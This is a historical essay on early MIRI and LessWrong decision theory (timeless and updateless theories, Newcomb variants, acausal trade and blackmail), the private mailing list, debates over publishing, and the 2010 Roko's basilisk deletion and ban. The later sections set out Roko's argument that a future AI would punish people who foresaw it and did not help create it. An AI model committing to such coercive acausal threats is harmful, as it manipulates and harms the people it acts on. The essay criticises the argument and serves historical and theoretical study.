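# Private decision theory discussion and secrecy about acausal ideas in early MIRI circles

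## The decision theory and the people behind it

In 2010 a small group of researchers and enthusiasts began discussing decision theory on a private mailing list. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The group was associated with the Singularity Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. That July, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, deleted a post on a related idea from LessWrong, the group's public forum, and banned the subject there for five years. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and in 2018 it adopted a policy of keeping research results internal unless it decided to release them. In all three cases people held back ideas, which is less common than holding back data or personal details. The events of 2010 are hard to follow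 without understanding the theory the group was working on.

### The institute and its circle

According to the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its early stated mission, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was the institute's term for a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for humanity. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning, and decision theory soon became one of its technical subjects.

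Much of the theory came from people who did not work at the institute. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, wrote the post that began updateless decision theory. Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, published *Good and Real* in 2006. Vladimir Nesov, a frequent LessWrong contributor, thought the book was closer to what friendly AI needed than the traditional treatments in philosophy or game theory. He listed it first in the decision theory section of *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research*, which he posted in October 2010. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who wrote as cousin_it, worked on restating the ideas in mathematical logic. *Anthropic Decision Theory*, by Stuart Armstrong at Oxford, dealt with choices by agents who may have copies of themselves. Roko, who posted under his first name, wrote the post that Yudkowsky deleted. In it, he argued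 that a future AI might punish people who foresaw it and did not help create it.

The institute was interested in decision theory because it expected AI to improve itself by rewriting the code that makes its decisions, and the AI's goals would have to survive the rewriting. Notes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2011) on a February 2011 conversation with the institute list this as one of the main questions in the theoretical groundwork for friendly AI. A LessWrong essay, *So You Want to Save the World*, identifies Löb's theorem as a technical obstacle. Roughly, this result in logic prevents a consistent formal system from proving that its own proofs are reliable in general. An agent trying to prove its successor trustworthy runs into this limit at once.

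In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) later set out MIRI's case for studying decision theory at length. They argue that testing is not enough because a powerful system may meet situations its programmers never imagined. Their example is an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce an oscillating circuit but instead turned the tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. They also argue that programmers cannot rely on an AI to repair its own bad decision theory, because it will judge proposed repairs by that theory and reject some good ones.

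Some readers doubted that any of this would help build an AI. A commenter on Nesov's list noted that it cited no existing AI research and worried that the forum might become "a mathematical social club". Someone replied that the main mystery was how to define the AI's goal, and that efficient programming came afterwards.

### Newcomb's problem and the two new theories

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) starts from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A superintelligent Predictor offers a player two boxes, and the player may take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque, and it holds $1,000,000 if the Predictor expected the player to take only box B, or nothing if it expected the player to take both. The Predictor has already left, and it predicted correctly in each of a thousand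 earlier games.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the dominant view among academic decision theorists, an agent should pick the act with the best effects. The player's choice cannot change what is in box B, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only B whether B is full ($1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000) or empty ($1,000 rather than nothing), so the player should take both. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should pick the act it would be gladdest to learn it had picked. If the Predictor is right with probability *p*, taking only B is worth $1,000,000*p* on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − *p*). Taking only B is therefore worth more when *p* exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

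EDT has trouble with a different problem, in which Yudkowsky imagines a study finding that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. A second study finds a gene that causes both the chewing and the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the rates are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum therefore protects both groups, but a simple evidential reasoner won't chew it, because doing so would be evidence of having the gene.

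Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory (TDT) to recommend both taking only box B and chewing the gum. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) summarized it as "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". He illustrates the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows what the other one shows, although no signal has passed between them, because both displays depend on the same arithmetic. Likewise, a player's choice and the Predictor's forecast both depend on the output of the player's decision procedure. A TDT agent therefore uses a causal diagram with a node for that output and works out what would follow from each value the node could take. Setting it to "take only B" also sets the forecast, so the million is in the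 box. In the gum case, no arrow runs from the decision to the gene, so the agent chews.

For some time readers had only hints of this work. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) said he was writing because he saw little hope of Yudkowsky publishing TDT soon, and a commenter complained about people who referred to the theory as though it were in print. Yudkowsky published a summary within a week. He wrote that a full account would take a small book and that he was unsure writing it was the best use of his time, which is an ordinary reason for not publishing and involves no claim of danger.

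Dai's own proposal became updateless decision theory (UDT). He asks the reader to imagine being an AI with source code S that has received an input X and must choose an output. The choice determines what happens wherever a program runs S, or something logically equivalent to S, on that input. The AI picks the output whose consequences across all those programs it most prefers. The theory is "updateless" because the AI does not first discard the possibilities that its observations seem to have ruled out.

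UDT and TDT give different answers to a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the coin lands heads, a TDT agent refuses to pay because it can no longer win the $10,000. A UDT agent pays because it follows the policy that looked best on average before the toss. In Dai's version the agent starts with $100, so paying leaves it with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

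McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, stated a later version of the rule compactly. For every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent computes EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) · U(E). The sum runs over possible histories E, M(*f*, E) is the weight the agent gives to a history on the supposition that it implements *f*, and U(E) is how much it values that history. The agent finds the best mapping once and then follows it, whatever input arrives. M is hard to define because an agent that will in fact refuse has to work out what would be true if its algorithm, a fixed mathematical object, gave a different answer. Soares and Fallenstein conceded in 2015 that nobody had a fully satisfactory account of such suppositions.

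### Trade and blackmail without contact

The same reasoning applies to interactions between agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the other player cooperates with some fixed probability *p*, cooperating earns 2*p* on average and defecting earns 2*p* + 1, so CDT always defects. But if the other player is an exact copy, the two choices must match, so each player gets either 2 or 1, and TDT and UDT both cooperate. Even if the other player makes the same choice only 90% of the time, cooperating earns 1.8 on average and defecting earns 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating earns more whenever the choices match more than 75% of the time.

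Acausal trade extends this to agents who are not copies and cannot communicate, but who know enough about each other to predict each other's choices. Cooperating might mean spending some of one's resources on what the other agent values. Suppose each agent cooperates only if it predicts that the other will too. An agent that plans to defect must expect the other to foresee this and defect as well, which leaves it with 1 instead of the 2 it could have had. Both can therefore cooperate without communicating.

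The argument has a gap, because mutual defection fits the same rule equally well, and each agent's choice depends on a prediction of the other's. A commenter on Dai's post asked whether two AIs that couldn't see each other's source code would cooperate at all, and admitted being confused about the answer. Another comment, on Yudkowsky's summary, listed "who acts first" in such timeless negotiations as an open problem. It compared the subject to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, and called it "very dangerous territory". That exchange was public in August 2009, eleven months before the ban.

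The danger is that threats can work the same way as trades. Suppose a threatener demands 10 from a target. If the threatener carried out the threat, the target would lose 100 and the threatener would lose 1. A target that decides only after receiving the threat would rather lose 10 than 100, so it gives in. A threatener that can predict this makes the threat because it will gain 10.

If the target is known never to pay, the threatener foresees the refusal. It would gain nothing by threatening and backing down, and lose 1 by following through, so it has no reason to threaten, and the target loses nothing. Refusing protects the target only because the threatener considers the target's policy before acting. A threatener that has bound itself to threaten and follow through, whatever it predicts, will not be deterred.

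| Target's policy | Threatener that predicts first | Threatener committed regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays | Target loses 10, threatener gains 10 | Target loses 10, threatener gains 10 |
| Never pays | No threat; neither loses anything | Target loses 100, threatener loses 1 |

How well refusal works as a policy therefore depends on which threateners the target expects to meet. Suppose a share *c* of threateners have committed to their threats regardless of the target's response, and the rest predict that response before deciding whether to threaten. A target that never pays loses 100*c* on average, and one that always pays loses 10, so refusal is the better policy only while *c* is below one in ten. A threatener can also gain by committing early if it expects targets to notice the commitment and give in, which is why a driver in a game of chicken might throw out the steering wheel.

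Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant in which the blackmailer has a copy of an AI's original source code, taken before the AI had any chance to bind itself to refuse. A CDT agent will not bind itself even when it gets the chance, because it treats the copy's decision as independent of its own. A UDT agent treats both decisions as the result of one computation and refuses. In acausal blackmail, the blackmailer does not even send a message. The target works out for itself that some distant or future agent would threaten it, and responds to that threat.

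Academic philosophers dispute the advice these theories give. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which presents a successor to TDT and UDT, and then published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He argues that a person who is already being blackmailed and can escape ruin by paying $1 should obviously pay, since "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, still treats the disagreement as unresolved.

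### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) also notes in *Information Hazards* that blackmail requires the target to know of the threat, so learning of it puts the target in the blackmailer's power. He defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom (2009) had already circulated a draft under the same title, so the term was available before the events of July 2010.

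Bostrom's catalogue sorts hazards by how information travels and by the kind of damage it does, but who gets hurt matters more for the history of the institute. Sometimes it is the person who learns the information, as with the blackmail target. Bostrom also describes a "knowing-too-much hazard", such as the grave danger faced by people who knew that Stalin's wife had killed herself. In other cases, the person who learns an idea is safe, and the harm falls on others when someone uses it. Bostrom's example is the thought that nuclear fission could power a bomb, which may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. He calls this an "idea hazard" to distinguish it from the hazard of detailed data such as a blueprint.

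If an idea could harm only the person who learns it, a fair warning may be enough, since an adult who reads on endangers nobody else. If it could harm other people, the reader's consent is not enough, and someone has to decide whom to trust with it. A closed group can keep working on such an idea if its members are careful, but keeping an idea within the group does not protect members from one that harms whoever understands it. Some ideas may do both kinds of harm.

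The word "true" in the definition also causes difficulty when the information is an argument. If the argument is unsound, its conclusion may be false, and a false conclusion falls outside the definition. But it is still true that the argument exists, and learning of it can hurt someone who wrongly accepts it. Bostrom calls this an ideological hazard. He imagines a man who is committed to obeying a scripture and would be harmed by learning that it commands him to drink sea water.

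Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable and look into it harder. He cites *Spycatcher*, which he describes as a rather dull book. It became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

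## The private decision theory list, 2010 to 2014

The list's archive is not public, so outsiders know about it mostly from members who mentioned the list in passing on LessWrong or copied their own emails there. *Timeline of decision theory*, a chronology that Issa Rice began, calls the list a private mailing list. Dai also described it that way in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. He reposted some of his old messages there because he sometimes wanted to refer to them and non-members could not read the originals.

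### The workshop and the list

The Singularity Institute held a small decision theory workshop early in 2010. Yudkowsky gave a short presentation on blackmail, and Armstrong wrote it up on LessWrong soon afterwards with Yudkowsky's help. In the write-up, a baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him. Each of them loses 100 if the affair comes out, and 10 passes from her to him if she pays. The baron has four tactics, and for each one he assumes that the countess knows it and gives her best reply.

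| Baron's tactic | Countess's best reply | Baron's result | Countess's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she does not pay | Pay | +10 | −10 |
| Reveal only if she pays | Do not pay | 0 | 0 |
| Always reveal | Do not pay | −100 | −100 |
| Never reveal | Do not pay | 0 | 0 |

The baron therefore chooses blackmail, and because the countess pays, he never has to carry out a threat that would ruin him too. This result depends on the baron working out how the countess would respond to each of his tactics, while she takes his tactic as fixed. Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage", and Armstrong argued that two agents cannot both hold it over each other. When a reader asked why the countess could not commit herself never to pay, someone replied that the model covered only a countess designed in a particular way. All of this was on the public forum a few months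 before Yudkowsky banned discussion of Roko's post.

The list was in use by April 2010. Drescher, Dai, Nesov and Slepnev took part, and there were other subscribers. At least some people joined by invitation. One LessWrong user said he was not on the list and asked who owned it. The member who had invited him told him that he had already joined. Members referred to the list openly, and one called it the institute's.

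The list was never very busy. In 2011 a member wrote that it could go "for weeks or a month between email". In another exchange, a subscriber who had seen no recent posts asked whether the list was still active and was told that it was, though nobody had posted for about a month. By 2014 it had stopped. A commenter addressed as Vladimir described the old list as dormant under *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI*, a LessWrong post inviting people to a new group. The new group's organizer had never heard of the old list.

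### Agent simulates predictor

The best-documented work from the list is on a problem called "agent simulates predictor", which began in public, in a comment by Dai on Yudkowsky's 2009 summary of TDT. Dai described two UDT agents playing the prisoner's dilemma once. Agent A has to decide within 10^100 steps of computation, and agent B has vastly more. B has time to simulate A, and once it knows A's move, it treats that move as settled and defects, as a CDT agent would. This removes the link between their choices that was supposed to let such agents cooperate.

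In April 2010 Drescher sent the list a one-player version based on Newcomb's problem. The predictor reasons from which decision theory the agent uses and how much computing power the agent has, both of which it knows, rather than simulating the agent in detail. The agent runs UDT and can simulate the predictor completely.

The agent runs the simulation and learns what the predictor has forecast. From then on it assigns the forecast probability 1 whichever choice it considers, so it no longer treats the forecast as depending on its decision. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything, so it leaves box B empty. The agent gets $1,000, whereas an agent that predictably took only box B would have received $1,000,000.

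This was awkward for UDT, which was supposed to do well on this kind of problem. Dai answered with two more variants on 12 April. In one, the predictor runs an exact simulation of the player for 10^100 steps and fills the box only if the simulation has chosen one box by then. The real player has 10^200 steps available, but loses by using more than 10^100. In the other, the player picks one of a million boxes, and the predictor has put $1 million in every box except the one it expects the player to pick. The player does better by being hard to predict. Dai concluded that other properties of a computation, such as how long it runs and how predictable it is, can matter as much as the decision it produces.

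In January 2011 he sent the list a possible solution, which he called UDT2. A UDT2 agent chooses which program to become and how long to think before becoming it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, A could become a program K that simulates both original agents and cooperates only if both become K within a time limit. If B simulates A and sees this, B can prove that A will defect unless B becomes K too, so B has a reason to do the same. Dai thought the same approach solved Drescher's problem but left out the details. Another member said that Nesov replied at once that UDT2 looked like a special case of the original theory. Dai later said he was not very happy with UDT2.

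Slepnev posted Drescher's problem on LessWrong in May 2011, with Drescher's permission, as an example of what the list was doing. He added a formal version in which the agent generates every proof up to some length M and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. The predictor generates proofs only up to a much smaller length N, but it has an extra axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent.

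The predictor can then reason that the agent has time to simulate it and so will prove that box B contains some amount X. The agent will therefore also prove that taking one box yields X and taking both yields X + 1,000. It would take one box only if it had found another proof that doing so yields more than X + 1,000. But if it did, its proof system would contain two incompatible proofs about what it received, which the axiom rules out. So the predictor predicts two boxes, and the agent takes two.

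Some readers thought the setup was unfair or incomplete. One pointed out that without its extra axiom, the predictor could not prove what the agent will do, and that if each side had such an axiom about the other, both systems would be inconsistent. Another noted that Slepnev had not said what happens if the predictor finds no proof. A third argued that a predictor should respond only to an agent's strategy, meaning its mapping from observations to choices, and never to the method that produced the strategy. This restriction would remove the problem by definition, but it would also exclude the cases that interested Dai, in which the time an agent spends thinking has effects of its own.

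### A small clique

Slepnev ended the post by asking whether LessWrong could help with such problems or whether the group should "keep working as a small clique." The replies favored openness. The member who complained about the gaps between emails wanted a decision theory section on LessWrong, where people could follow the discussion more easily than by email. He expected lower average quality but more good contributions. Another reader, who could follow only some of the mathematics, said Slepnev's decision theory posts were why she had stayed on the site.

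The post itself supports their view. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*, an index of posts on the problem, shows 76 comments on Slepnev's post and lists later work by five other writers, some of it from six or seven years afterwards. UDT2 took longer to reach the public. Slepnev mentioned in his post that Dai had a tentative solution, but joked that the margin was too small to contain it. *Timeline of decision theory* dates the first public description of the idea to September 2013, when Slepnev included it in notes from a MIRI workshop. In 2016 Dai called it the "obvious" next step for UDT and noted that others had made similar proposals. Outsiders waited more than two years for an idea that some of them could find for themselves, which is a real drawback but not a large one.

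The list may also have drawn attention away from the forum. In a discussion of why so few people on LessWrong worked on hard theoretical problems, one user gave this as a lesser reason than the chilling effect of the ban. Others blamed the difficulty of the subject. One participant had posted two problems on MathOverflow, a public question site for mathematicians, and got answers to both within an hour. He thought the bottleneck was turning vague questions into precise ones, which was slow work for him and for the people at the institute. If he was right, opening the archive would have had limited benefit.

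### Privacy and withheld drafts

No member has said publicly that the list was private because its ideas were dangerous, and several things count against that explanation. Drescher let Slepnev publish his problem, Slepnev asked LessWrong to join in, and Dai later reposted his own messages without any warning. Late in 2009, the institute's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* had listed decision theory among the "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI" that visitors could work on. The wording implies that the institute thought some other aspects were dangerous.

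A private list also lets people who already know the background send each other half-finished proofs without explaining everything to newcomers. After the ban, it had another advantage. The same member who wanted a section on LessWrong conceded that there was an "obvious advantage" to holding decision theory conversations somewhere the institute did not run, because he thought people could speak more freely there. The members may have had other reasons that appear only in the archive, but the public evidence suggests they used the list for convenience.

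The comments on Armstrong's blackmail post show a different kind of withholding. Someone who had attended the workshop, apparently Dai, wrote that he was staying out of the discussion because he was "incredibly confused" about acausal trade and blackmail. He had heard that very rough notes on related ideas, written by a couple of people, were circulating at the institute and at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group in Oxford. He had tried to get access to them and failed.

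If the commenter was Dai, he could not read notes on a subject that his own theory, UDT, had helped open up. He did not say why. The authors may have thought the notes were dangerous, or they may not have wanted to share a rough draft. His comment predates Roko's post, so the ban cannot be the reason. The comment shows that by early 2010 some writing on acausal trade and blackmail was reaching fewer people than the workshop did.

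Nesov later discussed the general subject publicly in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*. He argued that the advice never to respond to blackmail leaves most of the problem unsolved, because someone must first decide which situations are blackmail and which are trade. He suggested defining the difference by what each side would do by default, perhaps whichever course spends less of its resources on influencing the other, but he did not see clearly how to do this. He also asked readers to discuss only the concept and not to bring powerful AIs into the thread.

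### The argument over publishing

Danger became an explicit issue in 2011 and 2012, when Dai and Nesov argued on LessWrong about whether anyone should work on decision theory in the open. Dai worried that progress on friendly AI would also help people build unfriendly AI. He thought that even a complete solution to decision theory would leave so many other problems that the chance of building a friendly AI in time was tiny. He suggested that humanity might do better to wait for whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) or for a way to make people more intelligent. In that case, decision theory research would do harm if it made unfriendly AI even slightly more likely to arrive first.

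Someone making the same case in a parallel thread gave an example in which the research makes friendly AI ten times as likely and unfriendly AI only 1.1 times as likely. Whether that is a good trade depends on the starting chances. If friendly AI starts at 0.1% and unfriendly AI at 50%, the research adds 0.9 percentage points to the first and 5 to the second.

How much harm the research could do depends on how useful decision theory is for building AI. Dai's side thought that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, would fail because its decision theory is wrong. People trying to build practical versions did not seem to have noticed, so publishing a better theory might give them a missing part. An opponent replied that most people who had considered the question thought decision theory was a very small part of the problem, and that working on it brought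 talented people into AI safety. The person who had offered the numerical example agreed that decision theory was probably a small part, but said he had raised the question on the private list and had still not heard a strong argument that it must be.

Dai was also skeptical of a compromise in which researchers published only the safe parts. He thought it was hard to know beforehand which problems were safe, and hard to stop once the work had momentum, as he was finding himself. The problems also lead into one another. Someone who starts by asking what people really value soon needs a theory of preference, then decision theory, then a theory of uncertainty about mathematical facts. As more people joined, some would publish risky results by accident or to build an academic reputation. But Dai did not think secret research was an easy alternative, because secrets are very hard to keep and secrecy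 loses many of the benefits of the research, so it might do more harm than good.

Another commenter told Dai that Yudkowsky already agreed with these concerns and was set on having a small, closed team build friendly AI. Dai found this confusing, because the institute was supporting research associates who could publish openly and was putting out a list of open problems. He asked why, if people already knew about the danger, nobody had mentioned it when they discussed whether to publish papers on UDT. He added that he had only thought of the argument in its general form the day before. His question is the best evidence of what the theorists had been thinking earlier. They had discussed publication, and as far as Dai knew, nobody had objected that decision theory might help someone build an unfriendly AI.

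Nesov wanted open work at first and secrecy later. He agreed that an open project would be a bad idea once researchers were close to building something. But he thought a project closed from the beginning would probably never get going, because it would need enough theory to attract first-rate young mathematicians and to judge when it was ready for the final stage. He described the state of the theory as "nil", so he saw little danger in sharing it yet. Dai answered that if open research is hard to stop, people have to stop encouraging it well before the closed project begins.

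They also measured risk differently. Nesov granted that research might make unfriendly AI more likely within any given number of years, but he cared more about the chance of never solving friendly AI, since a world that has avoided catastrophe so far can still suffer one later. He recalled estimating that chance at about 95% if people worked on the problem before brain emulation arrived and 97% if they waited, so early research would raise the chance of eventual success from 3% to 5%. These were guesses, and a small error in either could reverse the conclusion. One participant objected that people should not accept a fairly predictable near-term risk for the sake of unpredictable distant effects, and wanted all research to halt until Dai and others with reservations agreed. He admitted that he was writing out of strong emotion.

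The people in this argument feared that someone would use decision theory to build a dangerous machine, which would harm everyone, whether or not they had read about the theory. In Bostrom's terms, this was an idea hazard. It was a different concern from acausal blackmail, because nobody in the argument claimed that learning decision theory would expose the reader to a threat.

Despite that argument, the work did not stay private. In 2013 MIRI advertised a week-long September workshop on the foundations of decision theory and invited applications from anyone with a strong mathematical background. The confirmed participants included Dai, Drescher, Slepnev and Yudkowsky. One LessWrong user who saw Dai's name on MIRI's website asked him whether he was worried about making matters worse, given his reservations.

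A reader similarly asked the organizer of the 2014 group whether a hobbyist might use its discussions to build an AI that got out of control. Another commenter called that danger incredibly tiny, since the work concerned how an AI should behave and not how to build one. Someone else replied that any eventual danger would be the sum of many small steps, and that researchers could at least choose which steps to bring forward. The organizer expected the group to eventually need rules about what was safe to publish, with the rest going only to selected people, but thought the benefits of open discussion were much greater than the risks.

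## Roko's post, its deletion and the five-year ban

While the private list was active, Yudkowsky banned a related subject from the public forum. On 23 July 2010 Roko published a LessWrong post called "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He was an intern at the institute at the time, according to the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong. A researcher who had worked on related problems at the Future of Humanity Institute later wrote that the post used "garbled versions" of that work, which the two had discussed. The work may have overlapped with the rough notes that a workshop attendee had failed to get a few months earlier, in which case Roko published a distorted version of something a few people had kept private.

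### The argument

The post was about a friendly AI, not a hostile one. Yudkowsky had proposed that such an AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Roko reasoned as follows:

1. An AI with this goal would want to exist as early as possible. More than 150,000 people die every day, and it could save them.
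2. People who understand the risks to humanity's survival can make a good outcome more likely by donating more money.
3. The AI reasons acausally. It can therefore adopt a policy because of the effect on people who foresee that policy, even if they live before the AI exists.
4. The AI is utilitarian enough to punish a few people unjustly if the threat saves many more.
5. It may therefore commit itself to punishing people who knew about the risks and gave less than all their disposable income. It could punish simulations of them, and many LessWrong readers held that a faithful copy of a person is that person.
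6. The threat can influence only those who foresee it. People who have never considered the matter are safe, and those who have thought about it most are in the most danger.

Because of the last step, a commenter compared the post to "BLIT", a 1988 story by David Langford about an image called a basilisk that kills anyone who sees it. Slepnev used the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011.

Roko meant the argument as an objection to CEV, though many later accounts present it as an appeal for donations. In the comments he asked for a different goal that would rule out "negative incentives" for people working to reduce the risks. When someone remarked that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob to the institute's gates than more money, he replied that he sided with the mob.

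Roko also thought donors could satisfy the AI cheaply by buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to give away the winnings. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, so the donor would win in some branch. Someone asked if he was really doing this, and he answered "sure".

### Where it fails

Most commenters rejected the argument, though *Roko's basilisk* reports that some complained that reading it had put them at greater risk. The simplest objection is that the AI gains nothing by punishing anyone. By the time it exists, a donor has either helped or not. Punishment would lower the AI's utility without changing that, so an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) would not do it.

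This objection did not settle the matter on LessWrong, because TDT and UDT can recommend keeping a commitment even when doing so no longer benefits the agent. An agent that hands over $100 in counterfactual mugging might also punish, if a policy of punishing had produced the payoff of 10. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2014 that most challenges to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma also weaken the objection.

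The donor also knows too little about the AI. A policy of punishing brings in extra help only if donors can distinguish an AI that will punish from one that merely lets them expect it. If they cannot, both AIs receive the same donations, but the one that punishes loses an extra 1 for every person who did not donate. The AI therefore does best if people believe its threat but it never punishes anyone. To rule this out, a donor would need detailed knowledge of how the AI makes decisions, which nobody has because the AI has not been designed. Yudkowsky wrote that no one on Earth, including himself, could arrange to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried.

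The donor must also single out one AI from all those that might exist. In the original discussion, Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI with the opposite demands was just as reasonable to imagine. Someone else thought even one in a billion was too high a probability for Roko's AI, and was told that 10^50 lives were at stake. Multiplying the two gives 10^41 lives, seemingly an overwhelming reason to obey, but an equally likely AI that punished donors would give an equally strong reason to refuse. In 2020 Roko himself compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because of what they stand to gain or lose in the afterlife. He thought both failed because there are many possible gods with conflicting demands.

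In his 2010 reply, Yudkowsky relied on a policy of never giving in to threats, which removes the motive of a threatener that predicts the target's response before deciding whether to threaten. He advised people to engage in beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail. He called this an obvious equilibrium but said a formal proof would have to wait for a better version of timeless decision theory. The policy is weak against committed threateners, and it requires a way to tell blackmail from trade.

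In December 2010 a commenter, apparently Nesov, wrote that the flaw he remembered in Roko's argument depended on this distinction, which he did not know how to formalize. Someone answered that he perhaps wanted a definition that would make it rational to resist blackmail, and that there might not be one. The same person suggested defining the status quo as a modified game in which the delay between moves grows without limit and players give no weight to later rewards or retaliation. Blackmail would then be a threat that leaves the target worse off than in that game. But the commenter saw no reason in game theory to treat such threats differently from any others.

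The objection about knowledge is the strongest. It holds even if the AI uses TDT or UDT, and it does not depend on how one distinguishes blackmail from trade.

### The deletion and Yudkowsky's reasons

Beth Singler's *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* (2018), a study of the episode as a form of implicit religion, dates Yudkowsky's reply to 24 July. He called Roko an idiot and told readers, in capitals, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to carry out the threat. He said he was banning the post because it could cause nightmares and could give distant superintelligences that motive. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about them this way knew the necessary details, and was not sure that he knew them himself.

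According to *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky deleted the post and all the discussion under it within four hours. In the notice he left, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", which was reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false, as he hoped. The notice also banned further discussion. Roko deleted all his own posts and comments and left the site.

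Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit in 2014 that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko and then deleted the post. He said he was shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get people tortured for thinking it, had promptly put it on the public internet. It had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about an AI built on CEV, and he regretted not making that clear. He had feared that some unknown variant of the argument might work, and he saw no reason to keep even an implausible variant on the site, since none could benefit readers. He reluctantly described the main obstacles to the argument and withheld others, because he worried that somebody might find a way around them.

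His 2010 reply supports much of this. He warned about distant blackmailers in general, without endorsing Roko's claim about CEV, and he already doubted that anyone had the necessary knowledge. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do "extremely evil things", and he referred to "a genuinely dangerous thought". Readers had good reason to assume that he meant Roko's argument itself rather than some unknown variant. His emphasis also changed between 2010, when he treated readers' distress as sufficient grounds for removal, and 2014, when he said the key fact was that the post had no upside.

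That last claim is open to dispute. Roko was pointing to a possible flaw in a proposed design for friendly AI, and such a warning is useful if the flaw is real. One critic argued that the ban made people slightly more likely to overlook this kind of failure when it mattered.

### The December 2010 dispute

The argument over the ban flared up in the comments on *Best career models for doing research?*, a LessWrong post by someone in Finland considering research outside a university. Roko, who had returned to the site as FormallyknownasRoko, wrote there that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas, and put the chance that they would harm him at about 1 in 500.

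Defenders of the ban pointed out that in an open debate, people could not understand why an idea was dangerous without learning it, and by then they could no longer choose not to. They added that people who trusted Yudkowsky's honesty should not suspect him of using the policy as cover for something else. A critic answered that the worry was about mistakes, not a hidden agenda, and that the community could find mistakes that one person missed.

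A user called Tetronian argued that correct friendly AI theory should contain no dangerous ideas, so finding one would mean the theory was on the wrong track. Yudkowsky agreed in this case, writing that Roko's post was wrong and that correctly programmed friendly AIs should not be a threat. According to another comment, the finished AI might be harmless, but someone could use the theory behind it to build a harmful one. Dai and Nesov discussed that danger in their later argument over publishing. It does not support a ban on Roko's post, which offered no help to anyone building an AI.

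The judgment was hard to check. One participant, who did not want to read a possible basilisk, tried to decide by counting supporters and opponents of censorship. Yudkowsky, Roko, Nesov and a user called Alicorn supported it, and five others opposed it. The participant gave more weight to the four. Someone objected that Roko had changed his mind after talking to Yudkowsky, so their views were not independent confirmation. Roko replied that he had discussed the matter by private email with Yudkowsky, in "a process of logical discourse", and with someone called Carl, but nobody else in the debate could examine the reasoning that had persuaded him. He said he had posted without thinking it through and had revealed more than he should have.

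Roko also told another user that, besides the knowledge Yudkowsky had censored, there was knowledge he had chosen not to post and knowledge that he "was never trusted with". He thought the people who held it were right to withhold it, because an altruist would expect its release to do harm. He did not describe it, and he was deeply discouraged when he wrote this. He said that five years of study, including time at the institute and in Oxford, had taught him mostly that people are "irrational, hypocritical and selfish" and that the future is "an impending train wreck". His remark is evidence that he believed the institute's circle had further secrets, but it does not show whether they were important.

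One defender of the ban argued that the post did not deserve protection if it was false, and that no informed person should want to see it if it was true. But banning a false argument also removes the replies to it, which people who have already heard the argument need. Someone else asked what kind of psychological harm justified a ban, since LessWrong's usual views could drive religious readers into serious crises and nobody proposed removing those. A supporter of the ban admitted to having no satisfactory answer.

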